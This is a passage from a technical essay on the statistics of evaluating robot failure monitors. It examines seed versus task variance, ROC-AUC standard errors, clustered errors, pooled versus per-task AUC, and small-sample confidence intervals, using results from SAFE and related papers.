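| Mahalanobis distance | 30.6 ± 2.2 | 22.3 ± 4.0 | 15.9 ± 9.6 | 29.2 ± 8.7 | 40.2 ± 15.5 |
| STAC | 28.0 ± 0.1 | 28.7 ± 0.3 | 21.5 ± 8.0 | 17.5 ± 9.8 | 36.4 ± 5.3 |

VLA-TuG has almost the same average on the new-signature split and on LIBERO-10 with π0.5, but its standard deviation is 0.6 on the first and 20.9 on the second. The 0.6 alone is not enough to call the monitor very stable because, as Podolinsky and colleagues caution, the spread on the fixed splits does not measure how results vary across different unseen tasks.

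STAC compares the part of the policy's last plan that the robot has not yet carried out with the start of the next plan, and flags a large disagreement as a sign of trouble. It is not trained, so initial weights and training data cannot affect it, which makes the cause of any variation easier to identify. With fixed unseen tasks, its standard deviation is 0.1 or 0.3. This small variation probably comes from the calibration rollouts, which change with the seed and set the thresholds used to compute the area. With three redrawn tasks, the standard deviation is 5.3 for one policy and 9.8 for the other. Since the monitor is the same in every run, nearly all of this variation must come from the tasks and their rollouts.

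Other differences confound the comparison between fixed and redrawn tasks. LIBERO-10 is a different benchmark, and π0.5 is a different policy from GR00T, the one used on the fixed splits. The number of unseen tasks also differs greatly, and an average over 56 tasks varies less between redraws than an average over 3. If tasks varied independently and the area behaved like an average over tasks, going from 3 tasks to 56 would shrink the standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{56/3}$, or about 4.3. The 20.9 would become roughly 5, and the 13.5 on LIBERO-10 with GR00T would become roughly 3. Both would still be well above 0.6, but the gap would be much smaller than the one in the table.

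The number of failures also matters. π0.5 failed 110 of its 500 LIBERO-10 rollouts, so three unseen tasks contain about 33 failures on average. The 56 tasks of the new-signature split contain roughly 320, if failures are about as common there as in the whole LIBERO-X set. Each redrawn test therefore has more rollout noise, which adds to the spread because different tasks have different rollouts. On the fixed splits, every run uses the same test rollouts, so their noise cannot add to the spread.

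The new-skill folds use the same benchmark and policy as the fixed splits, so they avoid two of these problems. All nine monitors that Podolinsky and colleagues tested vary more across these folds than on either fixed split, with standard deviations from 6.5 to 12.4. STAC's rises to 8.0. This is the best evidence in the paper that the choice of unseen tasks matters more than the seed. But it probably overstates the effect of drawing unseen tasks at random, because whole skills differ more than randomly chosen groups of tasks do, and one fold has only nine tasks.

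Not every monitor follows the pattern on LIBERO-10. SAFE-LSTM has a standard deviation of 3.5 with redrawn tasks and π0.5, but 7.1 on the fixed new-signature split. A standard deviation calculated from a few runs is unreliable, so single entries in the table deserve less weight than the agreement among nine monitors on the new-skill folds.

The Mahalanobis baseline has no initial weights, so its standard deviations on the fixed splits, 2.2 and 4.0, come from the shuffle of the seen rollouts. They are about as large as SAFE-MLP's 2.9 and 2.3. This fits the finding of Bouthillier and colleagues that data matter at least as much as initial weights, although three runs per split are too few to establish it.

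When the split is fixed, VLA-TuG's results vary more on seen tasks than on unseen ones. Its standard deviation on seen tasks is 5.0 in the new-task split and 6.6 in the new-signature split, compared with 1.2 and 0.6 on unseen tasks. This spread doesn't measure how hard it is to generalize, because the test uses a different set of seen rollouts for each seed, about 200 at most, but always the same unseen rollouts. STAC shows the same difference, with standard deviations of 2.3 and 3.7 on the seen tasks, and in its case none of the difference can come from training.

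Podolinsky and colleagues ran five seeds for each of eight held-out tasks on their real robot, a design that could separate the effect of the task from the effect of the seed. However, they report only one standard deviation per method across all 40 runs, 11.6 for VLA-TuG and 18.8 for SAFE-LSTM. Publishing the 40 scores, or the average for each task, would let readers see how much of this spread comes from the tasks.

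### What recent papers report

The number of seeds is easy to find in most papers, but it says little unless the paper also explains what the seeds change.

| Experiment | Runs | Do the unseen tasks change? | Unseen tasks per run | Standard deviation given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, simulation | 3 | Yes | 3 of 10, or 1 of 4 per robot type | Yes |
| *SAFE*, Franka arm | 5 | Yes | 3 of 13 | Yes |
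| Park and colleagues, simulation | 3 | Yes | 3 of 10 | Yes |
| Park and colleagues, real robot | 3 | Yes | 1 of 4 | No |
| *SAFECAST*, simulation and real robot | 30 | No seen/unseen task split | Not applicable | Not in the main results |
| Podolinsky and colleagues, new task and new signature | 3 each | No | 43 and 56 | Yes |
| Podolinsky and colleagues, new skill | 8 | Yes | 9–59 | Yes |
| Podolinsky and colleagues, LIBERO-10 | Not stated | Yes | 3 of 10 | Yes |
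| Podolinsky and colleagues, real robot | 40 | Yes | 1 of 8 | Yes |

Three seeds in SAFE give three different sets of unseen tasks, whereas all three seeds on the new-task split use the same set. The standard deviation across seeds will therefore usually be smaller on the new-task split, even for the same monitor. Podolinsky and colleagues report how often their alarm thresholds meet a target on unseen tasks, but they describe these percentages as trends rather than precise rates because their 14 LIBERO-X runs contain only ten different sets of unseen tasks.

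*SAFECAST* uses 30 seeds, by far the most. Averaging over more seeds reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the choices the seeds change. If every run is tested on the same rollouts, 30 runs include no more robot attempts than 3 do.

Park and colleagues report their real-robot results without a standard deviation or the results of individual runs. On the unseen tasks of their kitchen set, their monitor has an average balanced accuracy of 97.2%, compared with 87.8% for SAFE-MLP. Each of the three runs tests one task with 40 rollouts, so readers cannot tell whether the 9-point lead appears in every run or comes from a single task.

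*SAFE* reports standard deviations for all its ROC-AUC scores, but its detailed comparison of the monitor's alarm times with human judgments uses only seed 0. In that comparison, SAFE-MLP flags 40% of π0-FAST's failures on LIBERO after the first time step. The standard deviations of the ROC-AUC scores do not show how much this 40% would change with another seed or a different set of three unseen tasks.

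## Noise from few rollouts and from mixing tasks

The standard deviation of 5.9 for SAFE-MLP on the Franka arm includes the effects of splits and seeds, but also sampling error, which is present even in a single run. Each run tests the monitor on only 180 rollouts on the Franka arm and 150 on LIBERO-10. If the policy attempted the same three tasks again, it would produce different successes and failures, and the same monitor would get a different ROC-AUC.

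### The standard error of a single score

Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error of one ROC-AUC, which is how far the value would typically move if somebody repeated the test on a new sample of the same size. For a ROC-AUC of $\theta$ measured on $n_F$ failures and $n_S$ successes, it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (n_F-1)(Q_1-\theta^2) + (n_S-1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{n_F\,n_S}}.$$

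$Q_1$ is the chance that two random failures both score higher than one random success. $Q_2$ is the chance that one random failure scores higher than two random successes. The formula includes them because the failure-success pairs used to compute ROC-AUC share rollouts, so one odd failure affects every pair it belongs to. Researchers can estimate both from the scores themselves or use the approximations $Q_1 = \theta/(2-\theta)$ and $Q_2 = 2\theta^2/(1+\theta)$. The approximations assume a particular shape for the distribution of scores, but Hanley and McNeil found that other shapes give nearly the same standard error.

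On LIBERO-10, π0 succeeds in 85.2% of its rollouts, so three unseen tasks contain on average about 22 failures and 128 successes. SAFE-MLP's ROC-AUC there is 73%, which gives $Q_1 = 0.575$ and $Q_2 = 0.616$. The three terms in the numerator are 0.20, 0.88 and 10.56, and their sum divided by $22 \times 128 = 2{,}816$ is 0.0041. The standard error is the square root of this, 0.064, or 6.4 points. Treating the 2,816 pairs as independent would give 0.8 points, which is far too small.

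With a standard error of 6.4, a single run scoring 73 is compatible with anything from about 60 to 86 on the same three tasks. The table gives the same calculation for the other tests with three unseen tasks, along with the standard deviations across runs that *SAFE* reports.

| Policy and test | Failures, successes per run | ROC-AUC of SAFE-MLP | Standard error of one run | Reported standard deviation |
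|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 22, 128 | 73 | 6.4 | 11.85 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 69, 81 | 73 | 4.2 | 5.39 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 60, 90 | 80 | 3.9 | 5.72 |
| π0-FAST, Franka arm | 90, 90 | 64 | 4.1 | 5.88 |

Because variances add, we compare the squares of the standard deviations. On that basis, rollout noise could account for about 60% of the variance between runs with OpenVLA, 50% on the Franka arm and 30% with π0. These shares are rough because the reported standard deviations come from three or five runs, and because runs that hold out the same task share its rollouts, which reduces the contribution of rollout noise to the spread. Even so, a good part of the apparent sensitivity to the split or seed may be due to chance in a sample of 150 rollouts.

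Gu and colleagues attribute the large standard deviations in their results to differences in difficulty between tasks. This is probably right for π0, where the standard deviation of 11.85 is nearly twice the standard error, but it is less clear for OpenVLA.

### Why failures matter more than rollouts

OpenVLA and π0 have the same number of test rollouts and almost the same ROC-AUC, but the standard error is half as large again for π0. The reason is visible in the formula. Dividing out the fraction leaves approximately

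$$\mathrm{SE}^2 \approx \frac{Q_2-\theta^2}{n_F} + \frac{Q_1-\theta^2}{n_S},$$

so each outcome contributes an error that shrinks only with its own count. With π0, the 22 failures contribute about 90% of the variance. An unlimited supply of extra successes would lower the standard error only from 6.4 to 6.1, while 22 extra failures would lower it to 4.7. The better a policy gets, the more rollouts a laboratory needs to test its monitor equally well.

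The number of failures also changes with the split. If three unseen tasks produced only 10 failures in 150 rollouts, the standard error at the same ROC-AUC would be 9.3. On SimplerEnv, at a ROC-AUC of 85, the standard error is 7.2 for the eggplant task, which has 12 failures, and 3.8 for the cube task, which has 57. A plain average over runs gives both results the same weight.

Li and colleagues found an extreme case in the π0-FAST rollouts that Gu and colleagues released for LIBERO-10. The policy fails one of the ten tasks in all 50 attempts, and the other nine tasks account for the remaining 152 failures. A set of three unseen tasks therefore contains about 84 failures on average if it includes this task and about 51 if it doesn't.

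### Many rollouts from few tasks

The Hanley–McNeil formula assumes that each failure is an independent draw from the failures of interest. That is reasonable for unrelated patients, and for rollouts if the question concerns only these three tasks. But rollouts of one task share the same objects, instruction and typical mistakes. A thousand more attempts at the same three tasks would bring the formula's standard error close to zero without adding any evidence about a fourth task.

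Statisticians call such groups clusters. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies a standard correction for them to tests of language models, where several questions often refer to one passage of text. Take each item's result minus the overall mean, and let $D_c$ be the sum of these differences in cluster $c$. With $n$ items in all, the clustered standard error is very nearly

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}.$$

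Within a cluster, differences from the mean largely cancel out if the items are unrelated, but add up if the items tend to fall on the same side of the mean. Correcting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

A monitor's false-alarm rate is an average over successful rollouts, so the formula applies to it directly. For example, if three unseen tasks have 40 successful rollouts each and false-alarm rates of 5%, 10% and 45%, the overall rate is 20%. The ordinary standard error for 120 independent rollouts is 3.7 points, and the clustered one is 10.3. Even that is too low, because the clustered formula understates the variation between clusters, and the understatement is large when there are only three. Treating the three rates as three measurements and dividing their standard deviation by $\sqrt{3}$ gives 12.6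 points.

ROC-AUC isn't an average over single rollouts, so a bootstrap is more convenient. A bootstrap imitates a repeat of the experiment by drawing new samples from the data already collected:

1. Draw as many tasks as there are unseen tasks, with replacement, so that a task can appear twice or not at all.
2. Within each drawn task, draw failures and successes with replacement, keeping their numbers the same.
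3. Compute the ROC-AUC.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the standard deviation of the results.

Skipping the first step answers a narrower question, namely how the score would change with new rollouts of the same tasks.

With three unseen tasks, the bootstrap is crude. Its first step, resampling the tasks, can produce only ten different combinations, and one draw in nine consists of the same task three times. The bootstrap also understates the variance between tasks by a third, although resampling the rollouts counts some of their noise twice, which raises the variance estimate. A bootstrap over all thirteen Franka tasks, each tested once as unseen, would be much more trustworthy. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) raises the same concern about clustered standard errors. In simulated data where a model's performance on each task varied around an overall value, the usual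 intervals failed on small samples even with the clustering correction. The paper favours a Bayesian model that treats the variation between tasks as one of the unknowns.

### Recognizing a hard task is not detecting a failure

Clustering affects a score's precision, but mixing tasks can also change what the score measures. A pooled AUC compares every failure with every success, including successes from other tasks, whereas a per-task AUC compares them only within each task and is then averaged over tasks.

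A policy might close a drawer in 40 of 50 attempts and unfold a cloth in 10 of 50. Suppose a monitor outputs 0.2 for every drawer rollout and 0.8 for every cloth rollout, whatever the robot does.

| Failure from | Success from | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloth | Drawer | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Drawer | Cloth | 100 | 0 |
| Drawer | Drawer | 400 | 200 |
| Cloth | Cloth | 400 | 200 |
| Total | | 2,500 | 2,000 |

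The pooled AUC is 2,000/2,500, or 80%. Within each task every pair is a tie, so the per-task AUC is 50%. This monitor could help someone decide which jobs to give the robot, but once the robot has started on the cloth, the monitor cannot distinguish a good attempt from a bad one.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, puts the relationship in one line:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{between}}.$$

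Here $\lambda$ is the share of pairs whose failure and success come from the same task. In the example it is 800/2,500, or 0.32. The within-task part weights each task by its number of pairs, so it can differ slightly from a plain per-task average. With three tasks of equal size, $\lambda$ is at most one third, so at least two thirds of the pairs in a pooled AUC compare rollouts from different tasks.

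The gap between pooled and within-task AUC can be as wide in practice as in the example. Bulut studied attempts to predict from a language model's internal signals whether it would solve a mathematics problem. After four tokens of output, a reconstruction of a published predictor had a pooled AUC of 84.9% but a within-problem AUC of 49.6%. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) examined software agents that attempted the same tasks repeatedly. A predictor that used only each task's failure rate for a given model reached a pooled AUC of up to 94.5% and exactly 50% within tasks. Monitors that used the early part of a run mostly scored 50 to 55% within tasks. In replays under a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early helped only once the monitor's within-task AUC reached about 84 to 93%.

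In robotics, *Beyond End-Task Success* (2026) tests whether visual similarity can identify a stored experience that will work in the current scene. The AUC within scenes was lower than the pooled AUC in 62 of 65 cases. With 50 candidates per scene, the pooled AUC stayed above 70% while nearly every visual representation was at or near chance within scenes.

### How far this affects the SAFE results

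This problem does not affect the Franka score, because every task has equal numbers of successes and failures. A monitor that gave all rollouts of a task the same score would get a pooled AUC of exactly 50%. The Franka score of 64.2% must therefore reflect some ability to tell failed rollouts from successful ones. The unseen SimplerEnv scores are also unaffected, since they come from one task per robot and Gu and colleagues score each robot separately.

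Failure rates differ between tasks in LIBERO-10. Li and colleagues pooled the π0-FAST rollouts of all ten tasks and predicted each outcome only from its task's failure rate in other rollouts, which gave an AUC of 84.3%. The elapsed-time counter still scored 58.7% after the rollouts of each task had been cut to equal length. Neither figure is directly comparable with SAFE-MLP's 80.4% on unseen tasks, because the failure-rate predictor needs labelled rollouts of the tasks it is tested on. A monitor might still detect that an unseen task looks difficult. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a model that predicted the outcomes of new programming tasks with an AUC of 84.1% before the agent had started.

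A per-task score can also be lower than a pooled score because it covers fewer tasks. Li and colleagues scored a simple baseline that flags actions the policy assigned a low probability. Its pooled AUC was 63.4% on all ten tasks. Only seven tasks had at least five successes and five failures, and on those seven the pooled AUC was 58.6% and the per-task AUC was 58.3%. Nearly all of the drop from 63.4% to 58.3% therefore came from leaving out three tasks. A fair comparison between pooled and per-task scores has to use the same tasks for both.

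Per-task scores are noisy because each one depends on few failures. With π0, a LIBERO-10 task has about 7 failures in 50 rollouts, which gives a ROC-AUC of 73 a standard error of 11 points. A task that always fails has no AUC. The average over tasks is more precise than the individual scores, but researchers should state which tasks they left out and how many failures each of the others had.

### A new split changes the task mix

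The drawer-and-cloth monitor's pooled score can also change between runs without any change to the monitor. Suppose the monitor always outputs the task's failure rate. If a new split replaces the cloth task with one that the policy fails half the time, the pooled AUC falls from 80% to 66%. If the policy fails the replacement task as rarely as the drawer task, the pooled AUC is 50%. The per-task AUC is 50% in all three splits.

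Mixing tasks can also make a good monitor look bad. Suppose another monitor assigns scores of 0.5 to drawer successes, 0.6 to drawer failures, 0.1 to cloth successes and 0.2 to cloth failures. It separates the outcomes perfectly within each task, but its pooled AUC on the original mix is 36%, because most failures are cloth rollouts and most successes are drawer rollouts. The low AUC reflects a real defect if both tasks must share one alarm threshold, but it does not mean that the monitor cannot detect failures.

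Some of the standard deviation of a pooled AUC across splits can therefore come from which tasks, with their different failure rates, fall in the same test set. Averaging per-task AUCs removes this source of variation, but the average still varies with the split because a monitor may work better on some tasks than on others. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026), which scores robot rollouts by how well a model's predicted future matches what happens, reports AUCs from near chance on some tasks to almost 100% on others. The true range may be wider, because the published curves include only tasks where successes were more consistent than failures.

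### These tasks or new tasks

How precise a per-task average is depends on what the reader wants to infer from it. Let $S$ be the standard deviation of the monitor's true AUC across the $N$ tasks of a benchmark, and let $v$ be the variance that rollout noise adds to the measured AUC of one task. If a run tests $k$ tasks drawn at random, the variance of its average, as an estimate for the whole benchmark, is

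$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{S^2}{k}\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right) + \frac{v}{k}.$$

The factor $1-k/N$ is the finite-population correction. It reaches zero when every task has been tested, because then no task is left to be surprised by. For an estimate of the average over new tasks of the same kind, the correction has to go:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{new tasks}} = \frac{S^2}{k} + \frac{v}{k}.$$

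Both formulas assume that a task's AUC does not depend on which other tasks the monitor trained on, which is only approximately true.

For the Franka arm, $N$ is 13. With 30 failures and 30 successes at a ROC-AUC of 64, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of 7.2 points per task, so $v$ is about 51. Gu and colleagues don't report AUCs for single tasks, so the table uses an assumed value of 12 points for $S$.

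| Tasks tested as unseen | Standard error for the 13 tasks | Standard error for new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| 13 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

The choice of formula hardly matters with three tasks, but with all thirteen the standard error for new tasks is about twice as large as the other formula's. Quoting the smaller one would be misleading in a claim about robots doing new tasks.

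Adding tasks lowers the standard error for new tasks more than adding rollouts per task. Recording 240 rollouts instead of 60 for each of three tasks would lower it from 8.1 to about 7.2. Testing six tasks with 60 rollouts each would lower it to 5.7 with half as many rollouts in total. Miller makes the same point about language models, where asking one question many times removes the noise in each answer but not the error from the choice of questions.

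The formula for new tasks also assumes the benchmark is like a random sample of the tasks that matter. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that whether to cluster depends on how researchers drew the sample or assigned the treatment, and that correlation within groups is not a sufficient reason. The thirteen Franka tasks are not a random sample of robot jobs, and no formula can correct for the kinds of job they leave out.

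The engineer is adding one task, so she also needs to know how far the AUC on a single task is likely to be from the average over many new tasks. Under the same assumptions, even after testing all thirteen tasks, the true AUC on her fourteenth would differ from the measured average with a standard deviation of about 12.6 points. Nearly all of that spread comes from differences between tasks, which more runs on the original thirteen cannot reduce.

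## What a mean and standard deviation from three runs can say

On unseen SimplerEnv tasks, *SAFE* reports a ROC-AUC of 84.82±8.12 for SAFE-MLP, from three runs. The 8.12 is a standard deviation, which describes how much single runs differ. A range for the monitor's true average has to be calculated separately, and with three runs it is much wider than 77 to 93.

### Three meanings of "±"

For $n$ runs with scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and mean $\bar{x}$, the standard deviation is

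$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}.$$

The standard error of the mean is $s/\sqrt{n}$. It estimates how far the mean would typically move if somebody repeated the whole set of runs. A 95% confidence interval for the mean, or t-interval, is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The multiplier $t_{n-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution. It is larger when there are fewer runs, because $s$ is then a poorer estimate of the true standard deviation. It is 1.96 for a very large number of runs, 2.78 for five and 4.30 for three. If the runs are independent and their scores are normally distributed, 95% of intervals calculated this way will contain the true mean.

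A researcher could put any of these three numbers after the "±":

| Number after the "±" | SimplerEnv, 3 runs | Franka arm, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| Standard error | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Half the width of the 95% interval | 20.2 | 7.3 |

All three are in use. *Guidelines for selecting variability measure in limited-size ANOVA experiments* (Gabbrielli, Valkama and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of the journal *Nature Methods* in which error bars showed standard deviations in 45% of articles, standard errors in 49% and confidence intervals in 1%. Machine-learning papers are sometimes unclear about which they mean, according to the University of Edinburgh's teaching notes, *w2d error bars*. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, requires a checklist with every submission, in which it asks authors to state which measure their error bars show and which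 sources of variation the bars capture. Gu and colleagues do both. A letter to a pharmacology journal, *“Mean ± SEM” or “Mean (SD)”?* (2010), recommends dropping the ± symbol and writing "mean (SD)", which here would be 84.8 (SD 8.1).

The standard error gives the smallest error bar, so it makes a result look most precise. With many runs, the range within one standard error of the mean is a 68% confidence interval. With three runs it is only a 58% interval, as Motulsky (2014) notes in *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*. The range within two standard errors, a common shortcut for a 95% interval, is about an 82% interval with three runs.

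### Dividing by n or by n−1

Even when a paper says "standard deviation", the formula is ambiguous, because some software divides the sum of squared differences from the mean by $n$ instead of $n-1$. For the earlier example of 70, 78 and 86, dividing by two gives a standard deviation of 8, while dividing by three gives 6.5.

The usual reason for dividing by $n-1$ is that the differences are taken from the mean of the same runs. As *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* explains, the last score can be worked out from the mean and the other scores, so only $n-1$ of the differences are free to vary. The runs also lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, and dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects the variance for this.

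Dividing by $n$ instead of $n-1$ makes the standard deviation 18% smaller with three runs, since $\sqrt{2/3} = 0.816$, and 11% smaller with five. With a thousand runs, the difference is negligible. By default, NumPy divides by $n$ and pandas by $n-1$. Gu and colleagues don't state which they used. If their standard deviation of 8.12 came from dividing by $n$, dividing by $n-1$ would give 9.9, and the 95% interval for the mean would grow from ±20 to ±25 points. The calculations below assume they divided by $n-1$, which gives the narrower interval.

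### Three runs on SimplerEnv

The standard error of SAFE-MLP's mean is $8.12/\sqrt{3} = 4.69$. Multiplying by 4.30 gives 20.2, so the 95% interval runs from 64.6 to 105.0.

A t-interval can extend to a ROC-AUC of 105, even though the maximum is 100, because it assumes a symmetric bell curve with no upper limit. *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution* lists published results with the same problem from medicine and biology, such as a running capacity of 700±400 metres, where two standard deviations below the mean is −100 metres. NeurIPS also warns authors against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values.

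Cutting the interval off at 100 would remove the impossible values but wouldn't correct the lower end, which depends on the same assumption. It is better to calculate the interval on a scale without limits, such as the log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the ROC-AUC as a fraction, and convert back. Doing this approximately, from the published mean and standard deviation, gives an interval from about 54 to 96. The upper end is now possible, and the lower end is close to the 50 expected from guessing. The lower end changes by 11 points because it depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution, which three scores are too few to check.

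The standard deviation is even less certain than the mean. Under the same bell-curve assumption, its 95% interval is

$$\left[\,s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}},\;\; s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}\,\right],$$

where the two $\chi^2$ values are the points that a chi-squared variable with $n-1$ degrees of freedom stays below 97.5% and 2.5% of the time. For three runs they are 7.38 and 0.0506, so the interval for a measured 8.12 runs from 4.2 to 51. The upper end is impossible again, because scores between 0 and 100 can't have a true standard deviation above 50. Even so, three runs barely constrain the spread from above.

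For three runs, the chance that the measured standard deviation is less than $c$ times the true one is $1-e^{-c^2}$. The measured value is therefore below the true value 63% of the time, and below half the true value 22% of the time. Gabbrielli and colleagues simulated 10,000 small samples of each size and also found that standard deviations from two or three values were widely scattered and usually too low.

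The mean and standard deviation also leave open what happened in the runs. All of these sets have a mean of 84.8 and a standard deviation of 8.1:

- 76.7, 84.8 and 92.9
- 75.4, 89.5 and 89.5
- 80.1, 80.1 and 94.2

In the second set, one run did much worse than the others, and a reader would want to know which task it held out. In the third, one run did unusually well. Motulsky recommends showing the raw values wherever possible, and three scores take hardly more space than a mean and standard deviation.

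The SimplerEnv result is also an average over two types of robot. The calculation above treats 8.12 as the standard deviation of three scores, each averaged over both robots. If 8.12 is instead the average of two standard deviations, one for each robot, the mean would in effect be based on six scores. The interval would then be only about ±9, assuming independent runs and a similar spread for both robots. Publishing the six scores would show which interpretation is correct.

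### Is the interval too pessimistic?

Gabbrielli and colleagues would object to printing an interval of ±20. For small samples they recommend reporting the standard deviation as a description of the data, because large t-multipliers inflate confidence intervals. This is reasonable for describing the three runs alone, but readers of a results table usually want to know how the monitor would do on other splits, and the width of the interval shows how imprecisely three runs estimate that.

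Their other suggestion, pooling the standard deviations of groups with similar spreads, is more helpful here. For groups of equal size, this means averaging the variances and taking the square root. SAFE-MLP's four simulated results on unseen tasks have standard deviations of 5.39, 5.72, 11.85 and 8.12, which pool to 8.2. Pooling barely changes the estimate for SimplerEnv but raises its degrees of freedom from two to eight. The t-multiplier therefore falls from 4.30 to 2.31, and the interval narrows from ±20 to ±11.

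Pooling requires the four groups to have about the same true standard deviation, which is doubtful because they have different numbers of unseen tasks and failures. The groups also need to be independent, but three of them use the same ten LIBERO tasks. The ±11 is therefore best read as what the data could support under favourable assumptions.

### Five runs on the Franka arm

The real-robot result, 64.16±5.88, comes from five runs. Its standard error is 2.63 and the multiplier is 2.78, so the 95% interval for the mean is ±7.3, or 56.9 to 71.5. The 95% interval for the standard deviation is 3.5 to 16.9. Both intervals are much narrower than those for SimplerEnv, and neither includes an impossible value. Since the whole interval for the mean lies above 50, the five runs are fairly good evidence that SAFE-MLP does better than guessing on these tasks.

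The engineer also wanted to know what the same laboratory would get from five more draws. The mean of a second set of runs has its own error, so the range has to be wider:

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\,s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of new runs. With $n = m = 5$ this is ±10.3, so a second average anywhere from 54 to 74 would be unsurprising. For one new run the range is ±17.9, from 46 to 82. These ranges assume that the laboratory reuses its stored rollouts and the same thirteen tasks, and they treat the runs as independent although runs can share tasks. They don't apply to her fourteenth task.

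### What more runs would add

Suppose further runs on SimplerEnv left the measured standard deviation at 8.12. The intervals would shrink as follows:

| Runs | Standard error | 95% interval for the mean | 95% interval for the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.7 | ±20.2 | 4.2 to 51 |
| 5 | 3.6 | ±10.1 | 4.9 to 23 |
| 10 | 2.6 | ±5.8 | 5.6 to 15 |
| 21 | 1.8 | ±3.7 | 6.2 to 12 |
| 30 | 1.5 | ±3.0 | 6.5 to 11 |

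The first two extra runs help most. They lower the standard error by less than a quarter but halve the width of the interval, because the t-multiplier also falls. The row for 21 runs corresponds to the design of *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026), which tests confidence estimates for VLAs and averages over 21 seeds, each with a different split of the tasks.

The table is optimistic because it assumes that every run is a fresh, independent draw. Some choices are the same in all runs, such as the monitor's settings, and they push all the scores in the same direction. Bouthillier and colleagues show what this does to the mean. If single runs have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two runs have correlation $\rho$, then

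$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

The first term shrinks with more runs, but the second grows towards $\rho\sigma^2$. For example, with $\sigma = 8$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the standard error is 5.5 with three runs and 3.9 with 21, and it cannot fall below 3.6. With 21 independent runs, it would be 1.7.

Bouthillier and colleagues averaged up to 100 runs that differed only in their initial weights. Even on the problem where this worked best, the average was only about as precise as the average of two runs that varied everything, including the hyperparameters. On some problems, varying everything except the hyperparameters was nearly as good as using 100 independent runs.

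More runs also don't add new tasks. SimplerEnv allows only four ways to hold out one task for each robot, so at least one split must repeat by the fifth run. The ±3.0 interval for 30 runs would therefore describe the monitor's average over those four tasks, not its score on a new one.

### Averages over unequal sets of benchmarks

The summary column in *SAFE* averages each method's results over the simulated benchmarks, each of which pairs a policy with a set of tasks. Some methods don't work with every policy, so their averages cover fewer benchmarks. Methods that measure token uncertainty need a policy that outputs tokens, so they have results only for OpenVLA and π0-FAST. STAC and STAC-Single, a version that samples only one plan at each step to save computation, need a policy that plans several actions ahead. OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, so these two methods are averaged over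 the other three benchmarks. SAFE and the remaining baselines are averaged over all four.

Many monitors score lower on OpenVLA, so leaving it out raises the average. The table shows results on unseen tasks, with the average recalculated over the three benchmarks that all these methods share. LogpZO learns what features look like in successful and in failed rollouts, and the cosine method compares current features with the most similar stored ones.

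| | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | SimplerEnv | Published average | Average without OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 73.47 | 80.44 | 73.27 | 84.82 | 78.00 | 79.51 |
| Cosine distance | 69.45 | 84.64 | 70.31 | 71.32 | 73.93 | 75.42 |
| STAC-Single | – | 81.16 | 69.39 | 70.40 | 73.65 | 73.65 |
| LogpZO | 52.91 | 83.07 | 73.23 | 74.66 | 70.97 | 76.99 |

The published column slightly understates SAFE-MLP's lead over STAC-Single, which is 4.4 points there and 5.9 on the three benchmarks they share. The effect on the baselines is larger. STAC-Single leads LogpZO by 2.7 points in the published column but trails it by 3.3 on the same three benchmarks, and it falls from fourth to seventh among all the methods in the column.

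The error can also make a method look worse than it is. The best token method has a published average of 61.64 over two benchmarks, 16.4 points below SAFE-MLP's. On those two benchmarks alone, SAFE-MLP averages 76.96, so the gap is 15.3. Two averages can be compared only if they cover the same benchmarks. If a method doesn't work with a policy, that is a limitation, but a dash in the table shows this better than an average that leaves the policy out.

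### What an average over benchmarks hides

Even an average over the same four benchmarks can depend mostly on one of them. SAFE-MLP beats the cosine method by 4.1 points on average. It leads by 4.0 with OpenVLA and 3.0 with π0, trails by 4.2 with π0-FAST, and leads by 13.5 on SimplerEnv. Without SimplerEnv, its average lead is 0.9 points. Most of its advantage therefore comes from SimplerEnv, which has three runs, each with one unseen task per robot.

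The average also gives LIBERO-10 three quarters of the weight, because three policies attempt its ten tasks. A company that uses π0 has little reason to care about a mean that also includes OpenVLA. For anyone who already has a policy, the most useful results are the separate columns, with the standard deviation and number of runs for each.

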